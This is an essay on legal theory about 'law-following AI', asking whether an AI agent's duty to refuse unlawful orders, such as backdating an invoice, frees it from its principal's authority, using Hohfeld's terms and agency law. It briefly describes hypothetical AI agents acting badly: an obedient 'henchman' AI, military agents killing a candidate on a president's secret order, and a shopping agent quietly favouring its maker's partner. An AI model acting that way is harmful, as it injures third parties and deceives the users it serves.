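# Legal protection for law-following AI against principals' unlawful instructions

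## What is a law-following AI, and which legal relations are in question?

A law-following AI is an AI agent designed to refuse illegal orders and to refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending payments or filing forms, and not only by producing text. Its principal is the person or organisation that instructs it and on whose behalf it acts. Lawyers use the same word when people act for others, so a client is a lawyer's principal, and a company is the principal of the employees who sign contracts for it.

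Legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed the idea in *Law-Following AI*, published in the Fordham Law Review in 2025. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, roughly as broad as those humans bear, and to require the people who develop, deploy or use agents to make sure that those agents comply by design.

If an agent has a legal duty not to do what its principal demands, the principal may have lost the legal ability to demand it, and the agent may be free to disobey. Whether the principal may then punish, alter or discard the agent is a separate question. The same problems have long arisen with employees, soldiers, lawyers and whistleblowers, and the law has not treated them all alike.

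### What the agent refuses

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the law-following agent with an "AI henchman". Both are loyal: they act for the principal's benefit and according to instructions. But the henchman obeys the law only when breaking it would endanger the principal's interests, and breaks it when doing so would benefit the principal, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to protect the business. A law-following agent refuses to act illegally even when nobody would find out.

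In one hypothetical scenario set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate, and the agents hack the candidate's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier who received that order would have a legal duty to disobey it. An agent can also break the law while carrying out a lawful order. For example, an agent told to lower a company's tax bill might forge a receipt, whereas a law-following agent would look for a lawful saving.

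The proposal covers only some laws. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud), and they are open to letting an agent take some legal risk where the law is unclear. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, because immunity doctrines often shield officials and the state from later lawsuits or prosecution. The case is weaker for private principals. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that they have no strong opinions on how to regulate privately controlled agents, since law enforcement and civil suits are probably a significant check on them. An agent that keeps a company's books is therefore a marginal case for the proposal, even if the crime it refuses to commit is an ordinary one.

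### The law as it stands

No AI agent bears a legal duty today, because existing law imposes duties on persons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan concede that telling AIs to follow the law is at present "a bit like saying" that cows or rocks should follow it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) finds that AI systems are objects of law, not subjects, wherever the law has ruled on the matter. *Operational Agency* (2026) calls AI mere property, which holds no rights, bears no duties and incurs no direct liability. In November 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* reported that no AI or other autonomous system had yet received legal personhood, the status that companies and human beings have.

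Developers' rules for their AI models and the models' own tendency to obey the law can both be mistaken for legal duties on AI. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to comply with applicable laws, but this is a company's instruction to its product, and the company can rewrite it. Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026), adapted a well-known survey of why people obey the law and gave it to nine AI models. Such results bear on whether agents will comply, but they don't show that the law places a duty on them. Compliance still matters in practice because, as *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out, agents that act in the world will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal classification.

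### Legal actors: duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a new category, the "legal actor", to create the missing duty. An entity is a legal actor if the law attributes actions to the entity itself and imposes duties on it. A court could then ask whether those actions breached those duties. Unlike a legal person, which has both rights and duties, a legal actor need not have rights.

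Scholars who argue that an AI can have legal duties without legal rights start from the reverse case. The law protects young children and people in a coma but expects little or nothing of them, because they cannot reason about other people's rights and adjust their conduct. If an entity can hold protections without duties, the scholars reason, an entity can also hold duties without protections, provided that it can understand a rule and act on it. They answer the objection that an AI is only a tool by imagining a knife that can perceive that someone is about to use it for murder and can retract its blade. We blame the person and not the knife for an ordinary stabbing, but it would seem reasonable to require this knife to retract its blade.

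Slave codes, which bound enslaved people to obey the law but denied them its protection, are an ugly precedent for duties without rights. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this precedent in a footnote and reject it as a model. Whether AIs can continue to have legal duties without rights is disputed, and Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) concede that an AI accused of breaking a duty may need some rights to answer the charge.

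A more practical argument is that a company can replace a human bookkeeper, who is bound by criminal law, with an AI agent, which is not. Unless the law closes this gap, principals can give serious responsibilities to AI agents that have no legal duties at all. This is a good reason for the law to do something, but it does not show that the new duty must fall on the agent. A strict duty on the company might close much of the gap.

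Many offences also require a state of mind, such as an intent to deceive, and it is controversial whether an AI has mental states. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several solutions without settling on one. A court could infer intent from outward signs, such as the principal's instructions and the agent's written reasoning. Or lawmakers could define parallel offences for AI agents without the mental element, so that making a false statement to obtain property would be enough.

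In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Katalina Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises a different doubt, about the design half of the proposal. Hernandez Delgado accepts that it would be good to make unlawful conduct technically infeasible, but objects that systems trained by deep learning are not conventional code and do not run on fixed rules. A refusal that comes from training is a tendency that more training can weaken or remove, so the value of a duty to refuse depends heavily on whether the principal is free to retrain the agent.

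### Does the AI really bear the duty?

Lawbreaking by AI can be described more simply, without a new category. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares two answers to what he calls the Law-Grounding Problem, the difficulty of calling an AI's action illegal when no law applies to the AI.

On the Actual Approach, the law makes the AI a legal actor that bears the duty itself. "That AI broke the tax code" would then be true in the same sense as it is of a human accountant. On the Fictive Approach, the sentence is shorthand for saying that the AI did something that would have broken the tax code if a human had done it.

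O'Keefe acknowledges that the Fictive Approach has advantages. It doesn't change which entities the law recognizes, and it probably matches what people mean when they accuse a chatbot of infringing copyright. Lawyers already reason in a similar way about immunity from prosecution. They can discuss whether an act of the King of England was lawful by asking what would follow if he were not immune.

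He still prefers the Actual Approach, mainly because AI agents may come to act in ways that no human could. An agent might copy itself, delegate work to the copies, erase its own memory or deal with hundreds of people at once. A jury asked to imagine a human doing the same would have little to guide it. He adds that the Fictive Approach fails for laws written only for AI, since a human could not violate them. It also fits badly with respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes an employer liable for an employee's torts, because that doctrine requires the employee to have committed a tort. He admits that courts could apply the fiction there too, with one more change. Finally, lawmakers could more easily give rights later to an entity that already has duties, though they would not have to.

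The point about AI-only laws is hard to answer. The point about alien behaviour depends on the task. Humans often falsify dates, for example, so a court could easily compare an agent's conduct with a human's. The choice between the Fictive and Actual Approaches also affects the relation between agent and principal. Under the Fictive Approach, the agent has no legal duties that could conflict with an order. Its refusal is simply how the product works, and all the legal relations are among people and companies. The question of how the agent's own duty affects the principal's authority arises only under the Actual Approach.

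### Hohfeld's eight terms

Asking that precisely requires a finer vocabulary than "rights" and "duties". The standard one comes from the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things and shifted from one to another within an argument. He separated the four and paired each with another term, making eight in all. He thought formal definitions were of little use here, so he explained the terms by their relations and by examples.

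Each term has a correlative, which is the same legal relation seen from the other party's side, and an opposite, which is the position of someone who lacks what the term names. Most of the examples in the table are his.

| Term | Correlative (the other party's position) | Opposite (the position of one who lacks it) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim (a right in the strict sense) | Duty | No-right | A landowner can insist that a neighbour keep off the land. |
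| Duty | Claim | Privilege | The neighbour must keep off. |
| Privilege | No-right | Duty | The landowner may walk on the land. |
| No-right | Privilege | Claim | The neighbour cannot insist that the landowner keep off. |
| Power | Liability | Disability | A traveller who applies for a room and offers payment puts the innkeeper under a duty to provide one. |
| Liability | Power | Immunity | The innkeeper is open to acquiring that duty whenever a traveller applies. |
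| Immunity | Disability | Liability | A landowner keeps the land even if a stranger signs a deed selling it. |
| Disability | Immunity | Power | The stranger's signature transfers nothing. |

"Liability" here does not mean owing damages. It means being exposed to a change in one's legal position that someone else can bring about.

In Hohfeld's scheme, a privilege negates only a duty of opposite content. A landowner who has contracted to enter his own land has both a privilege and a duty to enter. The two are consistent because the privilege rules out only a duty to stay off. The relations also hold between particular parties. In Hohfeld's example, a man who owns a shrimp salad promises one acquaintance never to eat it. He loses the privilege of eating it as against that acquaintance but keeps it as against everybody else.

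### The backdated invoice

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to keep its books. The finance director tells the agent to backdate an invoice so that the company can evade tax. The agent refuses. The company wants to retrain the agent until it complies, or replace it with one that will. Suppose also that the law has adopted the Actual Approach, so the agent has a legal duty not to falsify the record, and that nobody doubts the order was illegal.

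Whether the order bound the agent is a question about power. An ordinary workplace instruction changes the recipient's legal position. For example, a clerk who had no duty to enter a particular invoice has one once the manager says so. If the director has no power to require unlawful acts (a "disability" in Hohfeld's terms), the instruction to backdate creates no duty, and the agent has a matching immunity. Agency law points this way for human agents, since it requires them to obey only lawful instructions. But showing that the director did wrong in giving the order doesn't prove that the order wasn't binding, because an order could be wrongful to give and still bind its recipient. Hohfeld describes a similar case, in which a landowner has promised one man not to sell to another. The landowner has no privilege of selling, as against the man who holds the promise, but still has the power to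 sell.

**Was the agent free, as against the company, to disobey?** The agent presumably owes its duty not to falsify records to the state or the public, so that duty does not settle what the agent owes the company. If the agent has a privilege to refuse, the company has a no-right, meaning that it has no claim to the backdated invoice and cannot treat the refusal as a breach of anything owed to it.

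A privilege to refuse an instruction does not protect the agent from retaliation afterwards. In another version of the salad example, the owners tell a guest that he may eat the salad if he can, but they do not agree to leave him alone. The guest wrongs nobody by eating it, and the owners wrong nobody by holding on to the dish. Similarly, an agent could be free to refuse while the company remains free to retrain it for refusing. Protecting the agent requires a separate rule, which might give the company a duty not to retaliate or remove its legal power to do something, such as end a contract, because of the refusal. Without such a rule, the company has the advantage, because the law currently treats the agent as property, and owners may ordinarily alter or discard what they own.

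*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) makes a similar distinction, treating a conflict between orders and domestic law as one hard case and a conflict between submitting to retraining and preventing harm as another. A designer could want an agent that refuses to touch the invoice and then lets the company retrain it. Any limit on the retraining would then have to come from the law that binds the company.

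## Does a duty to refuse cancel the duty to obey?

An agent's legal duty not to backdate an invoice does not by itself release it from a duty to the company to backdate it, because the agent owes the duty to refuse to the state or to a victim of the fraud, not to the company. The agent may well be free, as against the company, to leave the date alone, and one could argue that it is because nobody can have a duty to do what the law forbids.

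### Why the inference fails

To make this easier to check, let D(a, p, X) mean that a owes p a duty to do X. In the example, a is the agent, p is the company and X is backdating the invoice. Let s be the state or the victim.

If the company's order binds the agent, then D(a, p, X) is true. A privilege not to backdate, held against the company, is the negation of that statement: not-D(a, p, X). (Many scholars now say "liberty" instead of "privilege", as Matthew Kramer does in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (2025).)

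The duty to refuse is D(a, s, not-X). Getting from there to not-D(a, p, X) takes two moves:

1. **A change of content.** The agent owes the state a duty not to backdate, so it does not also owe the state a duty to backdate. In symbols, D(a, s, not-X) gives not-D(a, s, X).
2. **A change of party.** The agent does not owe the state a duty to backdate, so it does not owe the company one. In symbols, not-D(a, s, X) gives not-D(a, p, X).

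The change of content is plausible, but it is an assumption. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, includes it as an axiom. As *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) explains, that axiom makes an obligation to do something contradict an obligation not to do it. Some logicians have built rival systems without the axiom, so that the two obligations conflict without contradicting each other.

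It is a mistake in any system to infer what an agent owes one party from what it owes another. A tenant has no duty to the neighbours to pay the rent, but still has a duty to the landlord to pay it. Strictly, the agent's duty to refuse implies only that the state has a claim that the agent leave the date alone, and that the agent has no privilege, as against the state, to alter it. Neither conclusion concerns the agent's duties to the company.

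The agent may owe its duty to nobody in particular. Webb (2018), in *Three Concepts of Rights, Two of Property*, asks whether he owes his duty to submit a tax return to the tax authority, the public at large or no one, and observes that he can understand and perform it without knowing the answer. The gap remains even if the agent's duty is owed to no one, because it is still not owed to the company.

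A change in the duty's content is enough to close the gap only if the principal is also the victim. Suppose the finance director wants the invoice backdated to hide a theft from the company. The agent then owes the company a duty not to falsify the record, so s and p are the same party. The more usual case, in which the company stands to gain from the crime, is harder.

### One house, two buyers

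A person can owe incompatible things to different people. For example, a seller might contract to sell a house to Ann and then contract to sell the same house to Ben. The second contract does not release the seller from the first, and it is still valid even though it came later, so the seller owes the house to both buyers. The seller can perform only one contract and will be liable for breaking the other.

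The seller could break both duties by keeping the house, so they are not exact opposites. They become exact opposites if he also promises Ben not to sell to Ann, because he then has a duty to Ann to sell her the house and a duty to Ben not to. The agent's duties to the company and the state follow the same pattern.

When a seller contracts to sell the same house to two buyers, a court may have to decide who gets it. In a 1958 Maryland appeal, two couples, the Lissaus and the Hurds, had each contracted to buy the same property at the same price. Judge Hammond recounts that the lower court had refused to order a sale to the Lissaus, whom the sellers had turned away, and had approved the sale to the Hurds. A ruling like this settles who receives the property, but it does not mean that the sellers never owed anything to the disappointed buyers, who can ordinarily still claim damages. Scholars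 argue about how much such buyers can recover. Du Plessis, in *Breach of contract, enrichment liability and the double sale*, asks whether a buyer can claim the seller's profit from selling the same object twice, and finds that South African law generally does not allow this. The question would make no sense if the second sale had extinguished the first buyer's claim.

The example proves that opposing duties to different people can logically coexist. It proves less about unlawful orders, because both of the seller's contracts were lawful when he made them, whereas the company is asking for a crime.

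### Conflicting and contradictory duties

In his 1998 essay "Rights Without Trimmings", Kramer distinguished conflict from contradiction, which explains the double sale. A duty to do something conflicts with a duty not to do it, because nobody can fulfil both, but both duties can exist. A duty to do something contradicts a privilege not to do it, so if one exists, the other does not. D(a, p, X) can therefore be true alongside D(a, s, not-X), but never alongside not-D(a, p, X).

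He defends the same distinction for moral duties in *Torture and Moral Integrity* (2014). He argues that people who think conflicting duties are illogical put the word "not" in the wrong place. "I ought to go" contradicts "it is not the case that I ought to go", but not "I ought not to go", which adds a second demand without withdrawing the first.

Kramer also thinks that a duty survives even when a weightier one defeats it in practice. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch finds a badly injured pedestrian on the way. Helping is right, but it still breaks the promise, so the rescuer owes the friend an apology and a brief explanation. If the agent's two duties were related in this way, it should refuse to backdate the invoice, but it would still wrong the company by refusing.

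That result is hard to believe, because it would mean that a company deserves some kind of amends when an agent refuses to commit tax fraud for it. Kramer's theory does not force us to accept it, because he recognizes that some apparent duties never come into existence. If Edward launches an unprovoked attack on Frank, Frank has no duty to refrain from using the force needed to stop him, and owes him nothing afterwards. An order to commit fraud looks more like Edward's attack than like the lunch appointment. But we judge that from what the company is asking for, and could not have inferred it from the opposing duty alone.

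The other half of Kramer's distinction has also been challenged. Michael Green, writing in Jotwell (2025), an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, suggests that even a duty to do something and a liberty not to do it might coexist in one legal system. He imagines a Texas statute under which a woman who has an abortion owes compensation to the fetus's estate, while California declines to pass such a law. Under current American doctrine, both states' laws could apply to a Texan who has an abortion in California, so she would have a duty to pay and a liberty not to. Specifying that the duty arises under Texas law and the liberty under California law avoids the contradiction. Claims about an AI agent that works across borders must also specify whose law applies, since the agent may be free to refuse under one state's law but not under another's.

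### Would a coherent legal system impose both?

Many theorists deny that the law can require someone both to do something and not to do it. Stephen Munzer, in *Validity and Legal Conflicts* (1973), examines the doctrine that valid legal rules cannot conflict, which he finds in the work of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. Some of its defenders believe that a conflict between valid rules would be a logical contradiction. Others assume that a legal obligation is conclusive, so once one valid rule settles what a person must do, no other can require the opposite.

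The philosopher Hillel Steiner similarly holds that genuine rights never conflict with one another. *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* explains this view by comparing rights to traffic rules. Rights of way exist so that drivers don't have to stop at every junction to debate whose journey matters more, and they would fail at this if they gave two drivers priority at once.

Munzer thinks the doctrine about legal rules is false. He imagines one rule that requires doctors to treat people they find injured by the road and another that forbids it. The statements "the doctor treated the patient" and "the doctor did not treat the patient" cannot both be true. But rules are not reports of what happened, so the impossibility of obeying both does not show that one of them is invalid. Webb accepts that duties are conclusive but still resists the conclusion. He writes that each rule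 in a man-made system may set out what people must do, and that two such rules may require opposite things. Those who make and apply the law may then have to decide which takes priority.

Munzer's and Webb's view seems right as a description of real legal systems, which many people build over centuries. The demand for coherence is more persuasive as an ideal, since it is unfair to put someone in a position where anything they do breaches a duty. Kramer takes this worry seriously but thinks the remedy is to arrange institutions so that fewer conflicts arise, rather than to define duties so that they cannot conflict.

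Even if the coherence view were correct, it would imply only that the agent cannot have both duties. We could infer from the duty to refuse that there is no duty to obey, or from the duty to obey that there is no duty to refuse. To choose between these inferences, we need a further rule about which duty gives way.

### The missing premise

The inference becomes valid with one more premise:

*If the law forbids a to do X, then a owes p no duty to do X, whatever p has ordered.*

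The law forbids the agent to backdate the invoice, so the agent has no duty to the company to backdate it. Having a privilege to refuse means having no such duty.

The premise that a duty to refuse cancels the duty to obey is a rule of law, not a truth of logic, so a legal system could adopt it, reject it or confine it to certain kinds of wrongdoing. Agency law has such a rule for human agents, but it would still have to be extended to artificial ones. If lawmakers enacted the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues and simply listed the duties of AI agents, courts would have to supply the rule, so writing it into the statute would be safer.

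Lawmakers might instead provide that the duty to refuse overrides the duty to obey without cancelling it. The agent ought to do the same thing whether the duty to obey is overridden or cancelled, so the difference matters only after it has refused. If the duty is only overridden, the company can still describe the refusal as a breach, and might rely on that breach in a dispute with the firm that supplied the agent. The company would have no breach to rely on if the duty had never arisen.

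### A freedom in one direction only

In everyday speech, being free to do something usually includes being free not to do it. For example, an employee who may decline voluntary overtime may also accept it. The agent's freedom is narrower, because it may refuse to backdate the invoice but may not backdate it.

Hohfeld's scheme allows this because a privilege to do an act and a privilege to forgo it are separate positions. *The Order of Physical Law* (2025) calls them "positive" and "negative" privileges. Hohfeld describes a landowner who has contracted to enter his own land. The landowner may enter but may not stay away, which is the reverse of the agent's position.

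The agent owes the state a duty not to falsify the record. Its duties to the company may well leave it free to comply or refuse, since a company that ordered the backdating could hardly complain that the agent did it. But complying would wrong the state, so refusing is the only course that wrongs nobody.

Because the agent is free only to refuse, it cannot give up that freedom by agreement with the company, whereas an employee can give up the freedom to decline overtime by promising to work every Saturday. The company could persuade the agent to promise to backdate invoices, but the state's claim would stand because the company has no authority to waive it. If the added premise covers promises as well as orders, the promise would not bind the agent.

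The agent also gains no general discretion over its work. Its privilege to refuse covers only prohibited acts, so the argument does not free it from a lawful instruction it dislikes, such as one to reduce tax in a legal way it thinks is shabby.

### When only the company or the developer has the duty

Suppose lawmakers give the agent no duties and only forbid the company to falsify its records. D(a, s, not-X) is then false, so the argument about the agent lacks a premise it needs. The agent still has no duty to obey the company, so not-D(a, p, X) is true, but only because the agent, like a spreadsheet, has no duties at all.

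Scholars dispute whether this counts as a privilege. Green reports that Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore think a liberty is only the absence of a duty, which would make the spreadsheet as free as the agent. Green disagrees. Uzbek law gives two New Yorkers no duty to keep a contract about land in New York, but it would be odd to say that it gives them a liberty to break the contract, since Uzbekistan does not regulate them at all. An AI agent without legal duties is in much the same position, because the law does not address it and so gives it no liberty to refuse.

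The company's own duty to the state does not necessarily cancel what others owe the company. A court can ban a motorist from driving without releasing a dealer from a promise to deliver the motorist a car. Similarly, a law that bans the company from falsifying records does not by itself release a developer that has promised the company an obedient bookkeeping agent.

If the law instead requires the developer to build agents that refuse to falsify records, the original problem arises again between the developer and its customer. Suppose the sales contract promises that the agent will carry out every instruction from the finance department. The developer now owes the state an agent that refuses and the company an agent that obeys, just as the seller owed one house to both Ann and Ben. The developer's duty to the state does not void its promise to the company unless a further rule says that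 contracts cannot bind anyone to do what the law forbids. Under such a rule, the developer has a privilege, as against the company, to supply an agent that refuses to falsify the invoice. This privilege is also one-sided, because the developer may not supply an agent that would falsify it.

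## Can a principal's unlawful order bind an agent at all?

A principal's unlawful order generally cannot bind a human agent, because agency law gives agents a duty to obey only lawful instructions. An argument from the duty to refuse depends on this premise. An unlawful order cannot bind an AI agent today either, but that is because existing law gives AI agents no duty to obey anyone.

### What an instruction does

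An employer's instruction changes what an employee owes. The Colorado Judicial Branch, in notes to its model jury instructions, says that an employer has the right to direct how the work is performed and that the employee has a "correlative duty" to perform it that way. In Hohfeld's vocabulary, this "right" is a power, and its correlative is a liability. The employee is open to acquiring new duties, and acquires one whenever the employer gives a direction.

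When the finance director tells a human clerk to enter an invoice, the clerk comes to owe the principal a duty to enter it, which the clerk did not owe before. The power to instruct is the ability to create such a duty by speaking.

A principal's power to instruct an agent comes from consent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents to do so. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its Restatements summarise American common law and are not binding, though courts often follow them. The agent's consent covers more than the first task. According to an official comment quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), the principal can assess the agent, give instructions and end the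 relationship at any time while it lasts.

Agency also gives the agent the power to bind the principal. A company that appoints a sales agent, for example, lets the agent sign contracts that bind the company. Lawyers call this power the agent's "authority", which is easy to confuse with the company's authority over the agent.

### The rule for human agents

Under section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's text, an agent must follow every lawful instruction about the work from the principal or someone the principal designates, such as a finance director.

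O'Keefe and colleagues explain what the word "lawful" excludes. They quote the legal encyclopedia *American Jurisprudence*, which allows an agent to disregard an instruction if following it could expose the agent to criminal, civil or administrative penalties, or if the principal has no legal right to direct the act. They also cite comment c to section 8.09, under which an agent's promise to perform an unlawful act is unenforceable. An agent who carries out an unlawful order remains personally liable for the act.

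The rule about promises matters because the principal's power comes from the agent's consent. If a clerk could validly agree to falsify records on demand, companies could put that clause in every employment contract, and the limit on instructions would have little effect. Personal liability gives the clerk a reason to refuse, since the tax authority will not accept the employer's instructions as an excuse.

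An agent's duty to obey never extends to an unlawful instruction. This rule is stronger than O'Keefe and colleagues' description of the duty of obedience as "qualified by a higher-order duty to follow the law", which could suggest that the agent has two duties and the weightier one takes priority.

They use agency law as a baseline. They don't argue that it already governs AI agents, and they disclaim any "wholesale" application of it. Agency law developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to follow the law and are liable for breaking it. That duty and liability help stop principals from profiting while others bear the harm. An AI agent with no legal duties doesn't fit this assumption, so we can't infer from the rule that it already has the clerk's freedom to refuse.

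### From "no duty" to "no power"

Section 8.09 is about duties, so the principal's lack of power has to be inferred. Before the director orders the clerk to backdate the invoice, the clerk has no duty to the company to do it. Because the order is unlawful, the clerk still has no such duty afterward. An order is the company's ordinary means of creating duties, and the company could not have created this one by contract either. The company therefore lacks the power to impose the duty, which Hohfeld calls a disability, and the clerk has the matching immunity.

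Because of the immunity, the manager cannot end the clerk's privilege to refuse to backdate invoices by giving an order. A privilege can exist without an immunity. For example, a clerk may be free to leave the filing until tomorrow, but loses that freedom when the manager says to do it now.

This immunity is narrow. If the director writes, "Send the tax return by Friday, and date the invoice in March", the clerk presumably still has a duty to send an honest return by Friday. The company also keeps its other powers, including the power to take the clerk off the job. It may be a stretch to call such a limited protection a right, but it is enough to keep the unlawful instruction from binding the clerk.

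### Control is not legal power

Suppose a thief steals a password, logs in to the company's system and tells the AI bookkeeping agent to pay a bill, and the agent pays it. The thief has complete control of the agent but no legal power to instruct anyone at the company, even if the bill is genuine. By contrast, when a human clerk ignores the director's phone calls, the director has the legal power to give instructions but no way to make the clerk act.

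Agency law assumes that agents can disobey. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes an official comment that no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". An immunity is useful to a human partly because a human can learn that an order is not binding and decide to ignore it. Software may have less room to do so. Desai and Riedl find that when a principal requires an agent to pass on information, a human has "great room to disobey" and software has little. If the company can retrain its bookkeeping agent until it backdates the invoice, lacking the legal power to bind the agent won't hinder the company.

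Legal power over an agent is easy to confuse with control of it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) states that "the principal's authority never supersedes the law", and then considers a malicious user who tries to misuse an AI agent. The agent's training will often lead it to refuse, but the user may be able to switch to a model that never had that training. Switching gives the user control of a more obedient machine but does not give them any legal power.

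### An order can be wrongful and still bind

Hohfeld's landowner could still sell the land after promising not to. Similarly, under section 3.10, a principal can generally revoke an agent's authority by telling the agent so, whatever the two have agreed. If a company promises a sales agent a full year and then revokes the appointment in June, it has broken its promise and may owe damages, but the agent's actual authority still ends in June.

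Instructions can work in the same way, as these orders to a clerk illustrate.

| Order | Is the speaker free to give it? | Does it bind the clerk? |
|---|---|---|
| The director tells the clerk to enter a genuine invoice. | Yes | Yes |
| The director assigns the clerk extra work, having promised the board not to. | No | Yes |
| A customer tells the clerk to work faster. | Yes | No |
| The director tells the clerk to backdate an invoice. | No | No |

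The second row applies if the clerk's contract allows extra work and the clerk doesn't know about the promise. The director wrongs the board, but the clerk has to do the work. The customer does nothing wrong but has no power over the clerk.

A criminal law against soliciting tax fraud determines only whether the director may give the order to backdate. A rule like section 8.09 is needed to determine whether the order binds the agent. If a legislature fined companies for giving unlawful instructions to AI agents and did nothing else, it would leave open whether those instructions bind the agents. It could even decide that certain unlawful orders bind until a court sets them aside, as the law does in some other settings.

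### What the principal can forgive

A company can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duties to it. Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's text applies this to the duties of loyalty, such as the duties not to compete with the principal, accept benefits from third parties or use the principal's confidential information for other purposes. The agent must act in good faith, disclose the material facts and deal fairly, and the consent must cover a particular act or a type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the work. For example, a company can let a purchasing clerk accept a free holiday from a stationery supplier, provided that the company knows what it is agreeing to.

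The company cannot consent to the backdated invoice in this way, because the clerk's duty not to deceive the tax authority is not owed to the company. A single act can also involve both kinds of duty. Suppose a consultant asks a clinic's bookkeeper for a folder containing the clinic's price list and its patients' records. The clinic can give up its own interest in keeping the prices secret, but not the patients' claim to confidentiality.

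Consent also affects which orders are unlawful. An outsider who deletes a company's old drafts wrongs the company, but an agent who deletes them at the company's request wrongs nobody, unless some law requires the company to keep them. Refusing this request would not make an AI agent more law-abiding, but the agent would need to know who can consent for the company. For example, a finance director who is stealing from the company cannot consent on its behalf to an entry that hides the theft.

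The disclosure requirement is hard to apply to AI agents. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty unless the user had agreed to the arrangement after learning about the cheaper offer. Kolt points out that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or should know, which makes it hard to judge whether the agent has disclosed enough for the user's consent to count.

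### An order that fails to bind can still be expensive

Suppose a depot manager tells a delivery driver to ignore the speed limit, and the driver obeys and hits a cyclist. The order gave the driver no duty to speed, and the driver is liable for the cyclist's injuries. The company is also liable, regardless of whether the order was binding, because under section 7.07 an employer is liable for torts that employees commit while performing their assigned work. The employer is not liable if the employee was engaged in an independent course of conduct that was not meant to serve any purpose of the employer.

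Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains that rules like this one reflect a policy of letting principals act through agents without letting them escape the consequences of their choices. If principals could use the invalidity of their orders as a defence, they would be better protected when they ordered something illegal than when they ordered something merely careless.

*American Jurisprudence*, as O'Keefe and colleagues quote it, excludes from an agent's authority any act that the principal could not lawfully do in person. A company might therefore argue that its driver had no authority to speed, and so was not acting for it. This argument fails under section 7.07 for torts by employees, because liability depends on what work the employee was doing, not on whether the employer could lawfully authorise the speeding.

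A company can be liable for its software's output without a finding that the software had a duty to obey it. Desai and Riedl recount how an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available. The airline refused to pay, and a Canadian tribunal rejected its argument that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The case involved a mistake rather than an unlawful instruction, but it would be odd if a company were liable for its software's mistakes and not for harm that it told the software to cause.

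### Perhaps a prompt never creates a duty

The discussion so far has assumed a human agent, who can owe duties to the company. The American Law Institute's definition of agency requires two "persons" who both consent, and an AI system is not a legal person. Kolt quotes another official comment, under which a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" in the common law sense, and programs are instead "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. Desai and Riedl agree that AI agents are tools, which people build and set to work without any need for mutual consent. A principal's power to instruct comes from the agent's consent, so the principal has no such power if the agent did not and could not consent.

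On this reading, typing a prompt, like setting an oven timer, makes something happen but places nobody under a duty. The company has no power to give its AI agent a duty to enter any invoice, whether backdated or genuine. In symbols, not-D(a, p, X) is true for every X, before and after every prompt. The company has a disability only in the trivial sense that it cannot impose duties on a timer either, and there is no need to credit the AI with an immunity.

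The statement "unlawful orders do not bind AI agents" is true but misleading, because it suggests that lawful orders do. An order's lawfulness affects whether it binds a human clerk, but an AI agent is a tool, and no order binds a tool.

An order's lawfulness still matters for the people who work with the tool. If the director tells a clerk to prompt the AI to backdate the invoice, section 8.09 applies because the clerk is a human agent, and the order is not binding. If the director types the prompt instead, no human agent receives the order, so nobody can rely on the rule. As a company replaces employees with software, fewer people can lawfully refuse to take part.

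Current law probably treats AI agents as tools. Kolt calls this view the apparent consensus but notes two weaknesses in the official comment. The comment is qualified by the words "at present", and it cites a single article while passing over earlier scholars who disagreed. One of them had argued in the 1990s that when a principal uses a computer in the same way as a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Others think that the relationship between a person and a bot would be unrecognisable as agency. Kolt mentions a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law becomes stronger as AI agents become more autonomous. Greater autonomy does make an AI's abilities more like a human agent's, but it does not by itself give the AI the legal capacity to owe duties, which a power to instruct requires of its recipient.

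### If the AI becomes a legal actor

Lawmakers could give the AI this capacity by making it a legal actor. It would then have duties, perhaps including a duty not to falsify records, but it would not automatically have a duty to obey the company. O'Keefe and colleagues' definition requires a legal actor to have some duties but doesn't specify which ones or to whom it owes them.

Suppose a statute gives AI agents duties only to the public. The bookkeeping agent must not backdate the invoice, and prompts still create no duties to the company. The agent's duty to refuse can't conflict with a duty to obey, because it has no duty to obey. The company loses little, since it gets ordinary work out of the agent through technical control, without needing a legal claim to obedience. This is the simplest way to write the law, and it seems to be enough for what O'Keefe and colleagues want.

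Agency law already allows an agent to act for a principal while owing fewer duties than an ordinary adult would. Under section 3.05, any person can ordinarily be given the power to affect someone else's legal relations, but the duties the agent takes on depend on the agent's capacity. A fifteen-year-old shop assistant can make sales that bind the shop, even though the assistant could usually cancel their own contracts. Lawmakers could similarly let an AI agent make contracts for a company without giving the AI a legal duty to obey the company.

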